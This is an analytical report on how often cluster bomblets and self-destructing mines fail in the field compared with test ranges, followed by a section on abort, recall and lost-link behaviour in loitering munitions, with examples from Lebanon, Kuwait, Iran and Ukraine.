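To calculate a failure rate, researchers need to know how many munitions were used as well as how many failed. CMS had no figure for the number used in its sector, and Israel did not release one for the M85s it fired into southern Lebanon in 2006. King and colleagues worked out the number from the remains of the shells, each of which had carried 49 bomblets and left behind an empty casing and a separate tail unit.

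The researchers confirmed the use of M85s at 19 sites and studied six of them in detail. A Norwegian People's Aid team searched four of the six on and below the surface. Three sites yielded firm figures:

- At the first, near the village of Aytarun, at most four shells had left at least 19 duds, a rate of 9.6%. There were probably only three shells, which would raise the rate to almost 13%.
- At another site near Aytarun, three shells had left 17 duds, or 11.5%.
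- At Bafliyah, one shell had left six duds, or 12.2%.

Together that is 42 duds from at most 392 bomblets, or 10.7%. The researchers left out shells that had hit the ground unopened or opened too low, to measure the reliability of the bomblet itself. At Bafliyah, three such shells left another 43 duds. With those included, a quarter of the bomblets fired at that site failed.

The study's most serious weakness is how its sites were chosen. Clearance teams reported places where they had found duds, so the sample excluded any strike in which every bomblet exploded. At another M85 site, the Mines Advisory Group estimated a failure rate of only 1.5% to 3%, although it expected a fuller search to find more duds. The 10% figure may therefore be too high as an average for Lebanon, and King and colleagues did not present it as one. But this bias can't explain the findings if the true failure rate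 was 1%. At that rate, three shells would leave one or two duds, and the second site had 17.

The British Army fired 102,802 M85s in southern Iraq in 2003, and its commanders assumed a failure rate of 0.74%. Knut Furunes, a military bomb-disposal expert who worked there, told the researchers that he normally found two or three duds per shell and sometimes four, which implies a rate of 4% to 8%. This is one man's recollection, but it is closer to the Lebanese figure than to the British one.

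The table compares these results with the tests.

| Munition | Setting | Number used | Reported failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American self-destructing mines | Proving ground | Nearly 67,000 | No live mines left | 0.01% fail to self-destruct, according to the Defense Department |
| Volcano mines | Test | 564 | 25 duds, one of them hazardous | 4.4% |
| Gator mines | Gulf War, 1991 | 116,770 in the whole war | 1,046 duds in one sector | At least 0.9%, if the CMS data are correct |
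| M85 bomblets | Norwegian test range, 2006 | 9,408 | 104 duds | 1.1% |
| M85 bomblets | Three sites in Lebanon, 2006 | At most 392 | 42 duds | About 10.7% |

### Why field rates are higher

The Norwegian tests took place on flat ground covered with hard gravel, which suits impact fuzes, so the self-destruct devices were rarely needed. Of the 9,408 bomblets, only 35 armed but did not explode on impact. The self-destruct device worked in 26 of these and failed in nine, a success rate of 74%. The other 95 duds had never armed, so the device could not have destroyed them. Without self-destruct devices, the overall failure rate would have been 1.38% instead of 1.11%.

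On soft or overgrown ground, many more bomblets would depend on a device that fails about a quarter of the time. Many bomblets got caught in olive trees in Lebanon, but none got caught in the spruce trees that Norway once planted on the range.

The ground causes different problems for mines. Between 5% and 15% of scatterable mines come to rest on their edges, according to GAO, and the artillery-fired types do not arm unless they settle within 30 seconds. Mines can break apart on roads. In the Gulf War, blowing sand covered surface mines and exposed buried ones.

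The failure rate also depends on how the gun crew fires the shell. A bigger propellant charge makes the shell spin faster, which strains the M85's fuze more. In Norway the failure rate rose to 1.47% at the highest charge, and some Israeli guns can fire a more powerful charge than that. A crew under stress may also set the shell's fuze wrongly, so that the shell opens too low for the bomblets to arm.

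Heat, cold and age are harder to test. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1993) reports that 23% of the submunitions failed when the Army tested rockets cooled to -25°F. Those submunitions had no self-destruct devices, and the Army had not repeated the test at Gulf War temperatures. The chemical delay in an M85 ages faster than its other parts. King and colleagues doubted that age mattered much in Lebanon, where the bomblets were 16 years old and Israel had stored them well, but they expected worse results from old, neglected stocks.

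Published rates also depend on which test results they combine and which duds they include. A British sample of M85s had a failure rate of 2.3% in a 2005 trial. The Ministry of Defence averaged this with the 0.74% from earlier acceptance tests and reported 1.9%. Other sources claimed a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06% for the M85, which excludes unarmed duds because the sources considered them safe. King and colleagues reject that distinction because, in sensitivity tests, forces similar to rough handling or transport could arm an unarmed bomblet and then detonate it.

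### When the main mechanism and the back-up fail together

In Lebanon, about half of the M85 duds from shells that opened normally were fully armed, which means that both the impact fuze and the self-destruct device had failed. The overall failure rate was about 10%, so both devices failed in roughly one bomblet in 20, compared with about one in 1,000 in the Norwegian tests.

A bad detonator is a simpler explanation for the Lebanese figure than independent failures of the impact fuze and the self-destruct device, because it disables both at once. If the failures were independent and the self-destruct device failed in a quarter of cases, as in Norway, the impact fuze would have had to fail in about one bomblet in five, a high rate for ground that was mostly hard. The researchers found fuzes in which the delay had burned without setting off the bomblet, and they thought a faulty explosive component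 was the best explanation for armed duds with no visible damage.

The electronic mines are better protected against this problem because they cannot fire once the battery is flat, whatever else has failed. But the Defense Department told GAO that all American mines since 1970 have used the same self-destruct and self-deactivation design. Tests of one type are therefore informative about the others, but GAO noted that they could also all fail in similar ways. The Army found one such problem in the SLAM, a small anti-vehicle munition that did not self-destruct at the selected time. It suspended the weapon's use and told soldiers never to approach one that had been armed.

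### Sensor-fuzed submunitions

There is much less evidence about sensor-fuzed submunitions, the larger target-seeking kind that the Convention on Cluster Munitions permits in small numbers. Armies own few of them, and King and colleagues judged that a live-fire test large enough to be statistically meaningful would be too expensive. To be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 1%, a tester would have to fire about 300 without a failure.

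The M85's record is a poor substitute for data on sensor-fuzed submunitions, because these must use electronic mechanisms, and King and colleagues were pessimistic only about mechanical fuzes like the M85's. Even if sensor-fuzed submunitions failed as often as the M85 did in Lebanon, a container with the permitted maximum of nine would leave about one dud on average, compared with five from an M85 shell. A claim that they fail less than 1% of the time still needs evidence, and the M85 shows that a good result on a test range may be weak evidence of reliability in combat.

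### The dispute over "smart" mines

American officials call self-destructing mines "smart" and have argued, in the *Landmine Policy* statement and the December 2025 memorandum, that the mines leave no lasting danger after a war. In the memorandum, the Department of War also ordered the services to keep checking the reliability of the mechanisms in their stockpiles. Such checks can catch faulty mines. The Army once suspended a batch of artillery-fired anti-personnel mines that had failed a reliability test.

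FCNL calls the distinction between persistent and non-persistent mines "dangerously misleading", and one of its issue briefs cites experts who warn that the mechanisms often fail and leave mines dangerous for decades. The evidence from Kuwait supports the claim of frequent failure better than the claim of decades of danger. Many mines probably did fail to self-destruct, but the latest explosions that CMS staff described came a little over a year after the war, and a mine with a flat battery can't react to a passing vehicle.

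American military practice supports the clearance groups' view that deminers must approach every such mine as if it were live. Under the field manual, soldiers must treat any mine they find after its self-destruct time as unexploded ordnance. Bomb-disposal teams wait 22 days, the longest timer setting plus a 50% margin, before they approach Gators, and then normally blow them up from a distance.

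A self-destruct device can make a dud harder to clear. Deminers can push the slide of some older bomblets back into the safe position by hand, but the M85's self-destruct mechanism locks the slide in place. The M85 study was re-released after Lithuania decided to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions. In the accompanying *Notice of Re-Release*, Norwegian People's Aid warns that complex self-destruct mechanisms can make submunitions less predictable, and rejects the claim that any submunition can achieve a 1% failure rate in combat. It calculates that even at that rate, the cluster munitions fired into southern Lebanon in 2006 would have left about 40,000 duds.

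M85s failed less often than the American bomblets without self-destruct devices that Israel also used, although King and colleagues could not tell how much of the difference was due to the device. The argument about the number of duds is harder to answer than the one about percentages, because an army that trusts a lower failure rate may fire more bomblets and leave as many duds in a village as before.

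### Ukraine and Iran

Self-destructing mines have recently returned to use, but there is little data so far on how they performed. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025) describes growing photographic evidence that Ukrainian forces were laying anti-personnel mines, though on an unclear scale, and gives no failure rate for the US-supplied mines.

In March 2026, photographs from a village near Shiraz in southern Iran showed what four munitions experts identified as BLU-91/B mines, the anti-tank type in the Gator system. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran images appear to show land mines scattered by U.S. forces* (2026), this appeared to be the first American use of scatterable mines in more than two decades. The United States is the only party to the war known to own the system, and its Central Command declined to comment. Iranian state media reported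 at least one death. The Open Source Munitions Portal (2026) identified a fitting in an image of one mine that indicates the mine came from an air-dropped cluster bomb.

The photographs don't show that any mine failed. A Gator bomb of the type the Air Force used in 1991 holds 94 mines. At the official failure rate, about one mine would fail for every hundred bombs, while the field manual's range implies two to five failures per bomb. A Canadian journalist saw four mines in the village. They could have been working mines whose time had not yet run out, or the failures from a single bomb. We would need the date of the drop and the timer setting to know which.

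The victims may also have been killed by mines that worked as designed. Richard Weir of Human Rights Watch told CBS News that the self-destruct setting can make these mines explode hours or days after they land, which endangers anyone nearby. In its *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked when and where American forces had used the system, and what precautions they took against munition failure. If a clearance team near Shiraz knew how many bombs were used and when, it could calculate the failure rate, which CMS was unable to do in Kuwait.

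## How do loiter limits, abort and recall work on a loitering munition?

A loitering munition may fly for hours, but its final dive lasts only seconds. Fuel, search-area settings and the need for an operator's approval can all prevent an attack before the dive starts. After that, only an abort can stop the attack, and it must take effect before impact. If a bus comes into view within about the first 12 seconds of a slow munition's dive, the operator can still abort in time to save it. The same operator may have no time to do so if the munition flies twice as fast.

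### One sortie, from launch to impact

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) has published an outline of how its 135 kg Harop munition attacks. The Harop flies by itself to a holding area and circles there until an operator picks a target on video. In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts (2023) identify four points at which the operator can intervene: choosing the holding area, changing the route, approving the target and aborting the dive.

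The crew sets most of the limits before launch, including some they may not think of as safety measures. The SkyStriker, from the Israeli company Elbit Systems, can fly for one to two hours, depending on the weight of its warhead. The small Spike Firefly can stay up for 15 minutes, or 30 if soldiers replace its warhead with a second battery. Unless the crew also sets a software timer, the payload largely determines how long the munition can search.

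During transit, the munition usually steers itself. The operator follows its position on a laptop or tablet and can send it elsewhere. Some munitions begin transit far from any soldier. The American company Kratos has launched a Switchblade from a drone in flight, and its officials say this extends the Switchblade's reach by orders of magnitude. The Switchblade's 15-minute battery life still limits its search, but the attack can now take place far from the people who ordered it.

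In the search stage, the munition looks for a target within the area the crew has set. If the crew sets no area, the search area grows with the square of the munition's range. The Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter with a range of 10 km, can reach any point in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. For the Harop, with a range of 200 km, the circle is about 126,000 square kilometres, or 400 times as large. A holding area a few kilometres wide excludes nearly all of that circle if the munition's navigation works, but jamming can prevent this.

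What a loitering munition can detect depends on its sensor. The Harpy, an older IAI munition, searches for radar signals in frequency bands that the crew has programmed, so it can't find a radar that is switched off. To draw out radar signals in its 2020 war with Armenia, Azerbaijan reportedly flew old Antonov biplanes by remote control towards Armenian air defences, and Harops homed in on the signals of the radars that tracked them. Other munitions use cameras, and at least eight of the 24 types that Bode and Watts studied appear to have software that recognises targets or objects.

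The next stage, where it exists, is human confirmation. A SkyStriker operator selects the target on screen, which an Elbit official described as "really just dragging and dropping an icon". Watts and Bode (2023), in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)*, describe how IAI's smaller Mini Harpy combines a radio sensor with a camera. When the sensor detects a signal, the munition can point the camera at the source, so the operator sees what is transmitting before approving an attack. In the earlier example of a militia's false radar signal, the operator would see a customs post. The original Harpy has no camera and attacks without anyone's approval once it finds a matching signal.

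Confirmation and abort are both forms of human control, but only abort requires the operator to act to prevent a strike. A Harop does not begin an attack until its operator confirms the target, but it then tracks the target and dives by itself unless the operator aborts. The Switchblade also follows a moving target without further steering. An operator who confirms a target by mistake therefore has to notice the error and abort quickly.

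The warhead explodes when the munition hits the target or, on some types, just above it.

### How long is the abort window?

A munition that begins its final dive 1 km from the target and flies at 50 metres per second will hit the target in 20 seconds. That speed is realistic for a propeller-driven munition, though perhaps a little low, since the Brookings figures for the Harpy imply about 54 metres per second in level flight and most aircraft speed up in a dive.

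The operator can't use all 20 seconds. The video takes time to arrive, and the abort command takes time to travel back. The operator has to notice the bus, recognize it and press a button, and then the munition has to pull out of the dive. For illustration, we allow one second for the link in both directions and five seconds for the operator.

The time needed for the turn depends on speed. Suppose that the munition dives at 45 degrees and can bend its path upwards at 10 m/s², roughly the acceleration of gravity. To clear the ground, it must start to turn at least this many seconds before impact:

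(speed ÷ 10) × tan 22.5°

At 50 m/s, that is 2.1 seconds. Doubling the speed quadruples the turn radius, so the munition must start to turn four times as far from the target. It covers that distance at twice the speed, so the time doubles.

The abort window is what remains:

20 − 1 − 5 − 2.1 = 11.9 seconds.

The operator can abort in time to save the bus if it appears within the first 11.9 seconds of the dive. After that, the munition is within about 400 metres and an abort will come too late. The table repeats the calculation for faster munitions.

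| Speed | Length of a 1 km dive | Link and operator | Turn | Abort window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m/s | 20.0 s | 6 s | 2.1 s | 11.9 s |
| 75 m/s | 13.3 s | 6 s | 3.1 s | 4.2 s |
| 100 m/s | 10.0 s | 6 s | 4.1 s | None |
| 150 m/s | 6.7 s | 6 s | 6.2 s | None |

Doubling the speed halves the duration of the dive, but it leaves no time to abort, because the operator reacts no faster and the turn takes longer. At missile speeds, an abort during the last kilometre is impossible. The HARM anti-radar missile averages nearly 330 m/s, according to Brookings figures, so it would fly that kilometre in about three seconds, which is less time than the operator needs to recognise a bus.

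A longer or slower dive gives the operator some of the time back. If a munition at 100 m/s starts its dive from 2 km instead of 1 km, the window is about 10 seconds, but the operator has to approve a target that looks half as large on the screen unless the camera can zoom in. The Polish company WB Group gives its Warmate munition a search mode with a slow dive, which it says is necessary for selecting a target properly.

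The operator may also divert the munition just enough to miss the target. Moving the point of impact 20 metres to one side takes two seconds at the same acceleration, whatever the speed. That would leave a window of about two seconds at 100 m/s. However, the warhead would still explode, and 20 metres may not be far enough to protect the passengers.

Even with the slow munition in the first row, anything the operator notices in about the last eight seconds before impact comes too late to change the outcome. A bus travelling at 50 km/h covers more than 110 metres in that time, so it could be well outside the camera's view when the last chance to save it passes. People on foot also move, and several videos of strikes by the Russian Lancet show soldiers running from the target seconds before impact, apparently because they had heard or seen the munition coming.

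These numbers help us judge manufacturers' claims. Elbit says an operator can abort a SkyStriker attack up to two seconds before impact. That is plausible for a munition diving at about 50 m/s, since the turn alone takes 2.1 seconds in our example. But two seconds is the latest the munition can respond to a command, and the operator would have to spot the problem about six seconds earlier. IAI's claim that the Mini Harpy gives operators control "up to the last moment" can't be literally true, because any aircraft needs some time to turn.

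### How the main systems compare

Most of the information in the next table comes from manufacturers' advertising.

| Munition | Time in the air | Who confirms the target | What can stop the dive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy (Israel) | 9 hours | Nobody | The radar switches off |
| Chien Hsiang (Taiwan) | 5 hours | Possibly nobody | The radar switches off |
| Harop (Israel) | 9 hours | Operator, on video | Operator's abort |
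| Green Dragon (Israel) | About 90 minutes | Operator, on video | Operator's abort |
| SkyStriker (Israel) | 1 to 2 hours | Operator, on video | Operator's abort, until 2 seconds before impact |
| Switchblade 300 (United States) | 15 minutes | Operator, on video | Operator's abort |

IAI gives an endurance of nine hours for both the Harpy and the Harop, while Brookings gives 2.5 hours for the Harpy and six for the Harop. Newer versions may explain part of the difference, since IAI showed a Harpy with longer endurance in 2016. If nine hours is right, a Harpy has 120 times as long as a HARM to encounter the wrong radar, rather than 33 times.

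The Harpy has an abort function, but its operator doesn't control it. If the radar switches off during an attack, the Harpy breaks off and goes back to circling, so whoever controls the transmitter can stop the attack. A radar crew that realises what is happening can save itself, at least until it switches the radar on again. The officials in the customs post can't, because they don't know there is a transmitter on their roof. The function also doesn't protect a family driving past a working radar. In about 2000, IAI developed a data link for assigning targets to a Harpy remotely, but it still advertises the weapon as fully autonomous and "fire and forget".

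Taiwan's Chien Hsiang works in a similar way and is the newest weapon in the table. As of November 2022, Taiwan was due to receive 104 by 2025 and bring them into service later. Analysts think it could attack without human approval. It is unclear whether an operator could see the target, because Watts and Bode list cameras among its sensors but write in their accompanying report that it has none.

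The Switchblade 300 has the tightest loiter-time limit of the six, simply because it is small. Soldiers carry it in a tube and use it against people and light vehicles up to about 10 km away. Its American manufacturer, AeroVironment, says that the operator must positively confirm the target before a strike. The short time limit can make careful confirmation harder because it leaves less time to study the target before the dive.

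Manufacturers publish less about what happens when the munition finds no target. The crew can program the Harpy NG, the newer model, either to attack a secondary target or to ditch in an area they have chosen. The first option is more worrying because the crew chose the secondary target before launch, so their information about it may be many hours old by the end of a long flight, when the munition is about to run out of fuel. The Chien Hsiang's developers say that if it loses a radar's signal, it can circle for more than 500 km in case the radar comes back on.

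### What happens after an abort

After an abort, the munition usually resumes its search. IAI says that a Harop operator can abort an attack and then attack again with the same munition. This makes it easier to call off a doubtful strike, because the operator loses only a few minutes. But an abort may only postpone a mistake, particularly if the same object still looks like a target on the next pass.

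Deciding whether to abort is harder when the battery is nearly flat. A Switchblade 300 probably costs around $50,000, and an operator who aborts in the fourteenth minute is likely to waste it. In a comment on Bode and Watts's summary for the ICRC's blog, a reader argued that operators might attack an improper target rather than let an expensive munition destroy itself, since that would look like poor planning. The reader gave no examples, but loiter-time limits may make such a mistake more likely in the last few minutes.

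Ideally, troops would recover the munition, which Bode and Watts note is possible with some types. A US Marine Corps photograph in their report shows a soldier picking up a Drone40 during a training exercise, though this doesn't establish that soldiers would retrieve one with a live warhead. The Drone40 is an Australian quadcopter that weighs about 200 grams, fits in a grenade launcher and can fly for an hour. Troops can use it for surveillance as well as attack. Its small size and ability to hover make it relatively easy to land.

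Most loitering munitions are much harder to recover. A catapult or tube launches them, and many have no wheels or parachute for landing, since both would add cost and weight to a weapon meant to explode. Unless the fuze can return to a safe state, the soldiers who recover the munition also take on the risk that the abort was supposed to remove.

A return flight also uses fuel that could have extended the search. At the Harpy's implied speed of 120 miles an hour, flying to an area 200 km away takes about an hour of its 2.5-hour endurance, which leaves about an hour and a half to search. Keeping enough fuel to return would cut that to less than half an hour. A munition with nine hours of fuel, flying at the same speed, would lose a much smaller share of its search time, searching for about seven hours instead of eight. Recall is therefore most practical for the large munitions that stay up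 longest, but these are also the heaviest to land and carry the largest warheads.

The remaining options are ditching, which doesn't dispose of the warhead, and self-destruction. In March 2022, photographs from Kyiv showed several Russian KUB munitions that had come down without exploding, because of either malfunctions or Ukrainian jamming. One crashed onto a tall building in a central district and set fire to the roof. Self-destruction in the air avoids leaving a dud if it works, but the fragments still fall on whatever is below. Both methods are safest over empty ground, so the crew needs to pick a place before launch and the munition needs enough fuel to reach it.

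Recalling a munition requires a radio link, an airframe that can land, a fuze that can be made safe again and a crew that keeps fuel in reserve. Many munitions advertised with an abort function have only the radio link.

### How much control does the operator have?

Bode and Watts's study is one of the most detailed public surveys of how much these weapons do by themselves. It covers 24 types from companies in ten countries, including eight from Israel and four from the United States. Bode and Watts chose the types to include leading producers, newer ones such as Turkey and Poland, and weapons that had seen combat. The sample isn't random, so its percentages don't describe all loitering munitions. A few of the 24, such as the British Fire Shadow, never entered service. The study excludes Iran's Shahed-136, which flies to coordinates and is not designed to loiter.

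Bode and Watts drew on brochures, government statements, news reports, other catalogues and social media posts. They preferred material from manufacturers and defence ministries, since news reports may be wrong or deliberately misleading, but manufacturers have their own reasons to exaggerate. Until 2021, the Turkish company STM advertised the Kargu-2 as having both autonomous and manual modes. Then a United Nations panel reported that forces in Libya had used weapons such as the Kargu-2 that were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. STM denied that the Kargu-2 could do this and began to emphasise that a human performs every strike. Bode and Watts think STM probably changed its description of the drone rather than the drone itself.

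All 24 munitions appeared to have at least some automatic navigation. Most manufacturers said that an operator approves each strike, and a majority of the munitions were advertised or otherwise described as having an abort function. Bode and Watts nevertheless conclude that automatic targeting on weapons that fly farther and for longer may make human control "more nominal than meaningful". Their conclusion is about control over targeting in general, but several of their reasons also apply to the abort function.

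One reason is that people under pressure tend to trust a machine's suggestions. Bode and Watts cite the Patriot air-defence batteries that shot down friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An operator near the front line may be in danger, short of time and looking at a small screen. If the software has marked a shape as a vehicle worth attacking, the operator may approve the attack and then see no reason to reconsider during the dive.

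Another reason is the number of munitions. WB Group claims that one person can control up to ten Warmates in a coordinated attack. If all ten dived together at 50 m/s from 1 km away, the operator would have the same 11.9 seconds to check ten screens, or about 1.2 seconds each. In the earlier calculation, recognising a bus on one screen took five seconds. Even if the abort function worked on every munition, the operator would have no realistic chance of using it on most of them.

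But an informed operator who can see the target and has time to act does exercise control, even if software flies the munition and keeps the camera on the target. Such an operator has a great advantage over a mortar crew, which cannot call back a shell. The researchers Dan Gettinger and Arthur Holland Michel, whom Bode and Watts quote, suggest that loitering may improve the ability to tell combatants from non-combatants for this reason. An operator can watch a house for ten minutes, see children come out and decide not to attack.

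Bode and Watts don't reject this possibility. They want states to keep direct human assessment of each target as a safeguard, which would make little sense if such control were always an illusion. In their view, the operator needs to understand how the targeting system works and where it is weak, know enough about the situation on the ground, and be able to question the system's recommendations. They disagree with the manufacturers mainly about whether operators in combat meet these conditions.

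There is little public evidence about how well operators are trained. A US defence official said in 2022 that Ukrainians who already knew how to fly drones would need "some minimal training" for the weapons they were receiving. Ukrainian operators of the Phoenix Ghost, an American munition that can loiter for up to six hours, appear to have had a week-long course. A week may be enough to learn to fly it, but it is harder to say whether it is enough to learn when the software is likely to be wrong. Records of how often operators abort attacks, and how late in the dive, would be better evidence. Bode and Watts call on states to publish more about training and human control.

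The case for operator control is strongest when one person watches one slow munition over open ground. It is weaker in towns, where people and vehicles can appear from behind a building in the last few seconds before impact. Yet manufacturers advertise 18 of the 24 munitions for use in populated areas, according to Bode and Watts.

An operator who can abort an attack may still carry it out. In April 2016, an Armenian defence spokesman said that an Azerbaijani Harop had hit a bus carrying military volunteers and killed seven. If the Harop worked as IAI describes, someone chose the bus on a video screen and could have aborted the dive. That person may have recognised the passengers as fighters and meant to kill them, or may have seen only a vehicle. The wreckage would look the same in either case, and Bode and Watts could not establish how much control the operator exercised.

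## What happens to an abort function when the link is jammed, lost or attacked?

An abort command needs a working link, but jamming in Ukraine has pushed both sides towards drones that can finish an attack after they lose contact with the operator. When one of these drones loses its link, its software takes over and the operator can no longer abort the attack.

### Lost-link behaviours

A pilotless civil aircraft that loses its link follows a pre-programmed procedure until contact returns or the flight ends safely, according to George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology*, a project with the MITRE Corporation. Procedures differ between manufacturers, which makes it harder for air traffic controllers to predict what the aircraft will do.

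The designer of a munition has a further problem, because the safer behaviours usually mean giving up the attack.

| Behaviour | What it costs the user | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the attack | Nothing, if the target is right | Nobody can stop a mistaken attack |
| Keep searching | Little, though the munition may find nothing | It has longer to find a wrong target, and comes down wherever its fuel runs out |
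| Return | The attack, and the search time given up to save fuel | It brings a live warhead back over its own side |
| Ditch | The attack and the munition | An unexploded warhead lies where it fell |
| Self-destruct | The attack and the munition | Fragments fall on whatever is below |

Returning may be a good compromise if the munition has reliable navigation, enough fuel and a way to land. But armies that jam control links often jam satellite navigation too, so the munition may not find its way back. Some stray drones have crossed into neighbouring countries.

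A setting determines how DeltaQuad's tactical drone, the Evo Tactical, responds to a lost link. *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*, in the drone's manual, lists several options, including shutting off the motors. By default, the drone continues a planned mission, because its users expect to lose contact when they fly with its "stealth switch" on. DeltaQuad warns users to check the setting before they pause the drone in flight, because if the trigger is off and the link then fails, the drone stays in its holding pattern and the pilot can't give it new commands.

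The designer also has to choose how long a silence must last before it counts as a lost link. A hill or a building can block a signal for a second or two, and a munition that ditched every time would be useless. But if the software waits ten seconds, a munition flying at 50 metres per second covers 500 metres before it responds. That delay hardly matters in transit, but in a 20-second dive it uses up most of the 12 seconds or so in which an abort could have worked.

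A Russian Shahed attack drone that loses remote guidance normally looks for a target until its fuel runs out, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president, in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026). He thinks Russia used a different program on 2 December 2026, when 29 jet-powered drones attacked Kyiv and its suburbs. Ukraine was jamming both satellite navigation and radio control, and by his account the drones fell back on their own guidance and struck more or less anywhere. The attack killed nine people and damaged four apartment buildings, the National Opera House and the German Embassy.

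UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* gives the same account, but it relies on Beskrestnov too. A scattered pattern of strikes is weak evidence of what the software was doing, and examining the wreckage would give better evidence. It is unclear whether jamming made the attack deadlier, since operators with a working link might have chosen targets where more people would have died.

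### Why drones in Ukraine finish attacks alone

Jamming has brought down many Russian and Ukrainian drones before they reached their targets. In the most common answer, described in the Reuters report *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025), the pilot finds a target on camera and locks the drone onto its image. Software then steers the drone towards the target, even if the pilot loses contact. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told Reuters that without the system he could not have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 km away. Ukraine has introduced dozens of such systems, some in thousands of drones.

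The military benefit seems to be large. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20% to 70–80%. An army would then need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The study relies on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have an interest in impressive figures, and it notes that a strike may count as precise enough if it lands within a "reasonable radius". But even half the reported improvement would be hard for an army short of soldiers to refuse.

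CSIS also found that humans still made the decision to attack and could override the autonomous functions. An override needs a link, however, so if jamming cuts the link after the pilot has started an attack, the pilot can no longer stop it.

As software improves, more time passes between the pilot's decision to lock on and impact. According to CSIS, drones used to recognise targets from about 300 metres, but now do so from 1 km on average in combat and up to 2 km in good conditions. At 50 metres per second, a drone takes six seconds to reach a target 300 metres away and 40 seconds to reach one 2 km away. If the link fails just after lock-on at 2 km, the pilot can't respond if a soldier surrenders or a family walks up to the target vehicle during those 40 seconds.

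The link can also fail without jamming. 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on a Business Insider interview, quotes Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment. He says the Hornet strike drone is linked to its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal but may lose the signal in a sharp turn or a steep dive. The drone then completes the attack using target lock. On such a drone, an abort function is least dependable during the dive, when the operator would need it.

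Ukraine has used the same kind of guidance far from the front. In Operation Spiderweb, on 1 June 2025, 117 Ukrainian drones attacked air bases deep inside Russia. *The Machines Aren’t Waiting*, an article by the Canadian peace group Project Ploughshares, reports that humans chose the targets, but that once a drone had locked on, it could strike even if its communications were cut. Ukraine's defence ministry also describes long-range drones that find their position by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images, then switch from manual to autonomous control for the final approach, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026).

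Finishing an attack on a target that a person has marked is different from choosing the target. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) distinguish "last mile" targeting, a fallback for weapons that have lost contact with their operator, from systems that act autonomously throughout an engagement. They argue that a criticism of one kind of military AI may not apply to another. A drone that follows the tank its pilot chose is rather like a shell in flight, because nobody can call it back but a person picked its target. The distinction is less clear when the software can shift the aim. Mex told Reuters that his system has learned to recognise cars and motorcycles, and that if he sets a point during the approach, it adjusts to a car by itself.

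The operators of a Russian drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 had sent it towards a particular petrol station, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which draws on a New York Times investigation. On the last stretch the drone selected a target by itself, apparently with software trained to recognise propane tanks. It failed to get round a building and exploded nearby, killing three people. Experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop, according to Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026).

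"Fully autonomous" slightly overstates the drone's independence, because people chose the petrol station as the target. Civilians surrounded it, so a perfect targeting system might have killed more people. But Ukrainian experts identified other drones of this kind partly by their lack of remote-control antennas, and neither better training nor a stronger signal would let an operator abort a drone that has no receiver.

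The military analyst Oleksandr Kovalenko, quoted in InternetUA's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), expects operators to remain necessary because they can guide a drone to the right area before it starts to search alone. If the drone flew 200 km unsupervised, he warns, an error on the way could endanger friendly troops or civilians.

### Keeping the link instead

Fibre-optic control is an alternative to autonomy when radio links are jammed. A drone that trails a fibre-optic cable has no radio signal to jam, and its pilot can watch and steer until impact. According to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026), such drones now make up 70% of those that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The pilot can still abort unless the cable breaks, but the cable's length limits the drone's range.

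Over longer distances, Russia has turned to mesh networks, in which each drone's radio relays signals for the others. *Very difficult to defeat* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes a strike on a Kyiv business centre in which one jet-powered drone hit the building while another circled almost 3 km above, relaying commands and video. Russia needed an alternative to Starlink because, in February 2026, SpaceX, a private company, blocked the unauthorised terminals Russian forces were using. This cut the control link for a whole class of weapons without any jamming.

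These links let operators abort a strike, but operators may not want to. Moroziuk reports that Russian operators use the video to hunt for civilian infrastructure in Kyiv, so a better link can help them hit a chosen building as well as spare one.

### When the link comes back

Contact often returns after a few seconds, and the designer has to decide what the munition may do once it does. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, addresses this question in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute. He calls the set of actions that software may carry out without new human input its "permission state".

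Oktenli imagines a loitering munition that has permission to attack within an area its commander has approved. Its link drops, its satellite navigation becomes unreliable and decoys confuse its sensors, so the software correctly withdraws permission. Then the link briefly returns, or one good position reading arrives. If the software treats recovery as the reverse of failure, that alone can restore full permission, although nobody has checked whether the target is still the right one. An enemy who understood this could supply the reading that restores permission.

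Oktenli's rule is to withdraw permission immediately and restore it slowly. A thermostat similarly turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20, so that it doesn't switch constantly around one temperature. Before a weapon regains permission, Oktenli wants sustained good readings, confirmation from an independent source, new input from an operator, or some combination of these. He also wants each permission tied to the evidence that justified it. If the tracked object or the software's estimate of its position changes before the strike, the old permission should lapse.

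The rule applies only to commands that grant permission. An abort command that arrives as soon as contact is restored should take effect at once, because it narrows what the weapon may do.

Oktenli argues that American policy already points this way. Under the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, a weapon that can't complete an engagement within its limits on time, place and other conditions should end it or ask the operator for further input. But he finds no standard test of how a weapon's permissions change during an attack on its signals. He suggests that testers plot these permissions over time and check whether repeated short bursts of interference make the weapon switch between attacking and holding back.

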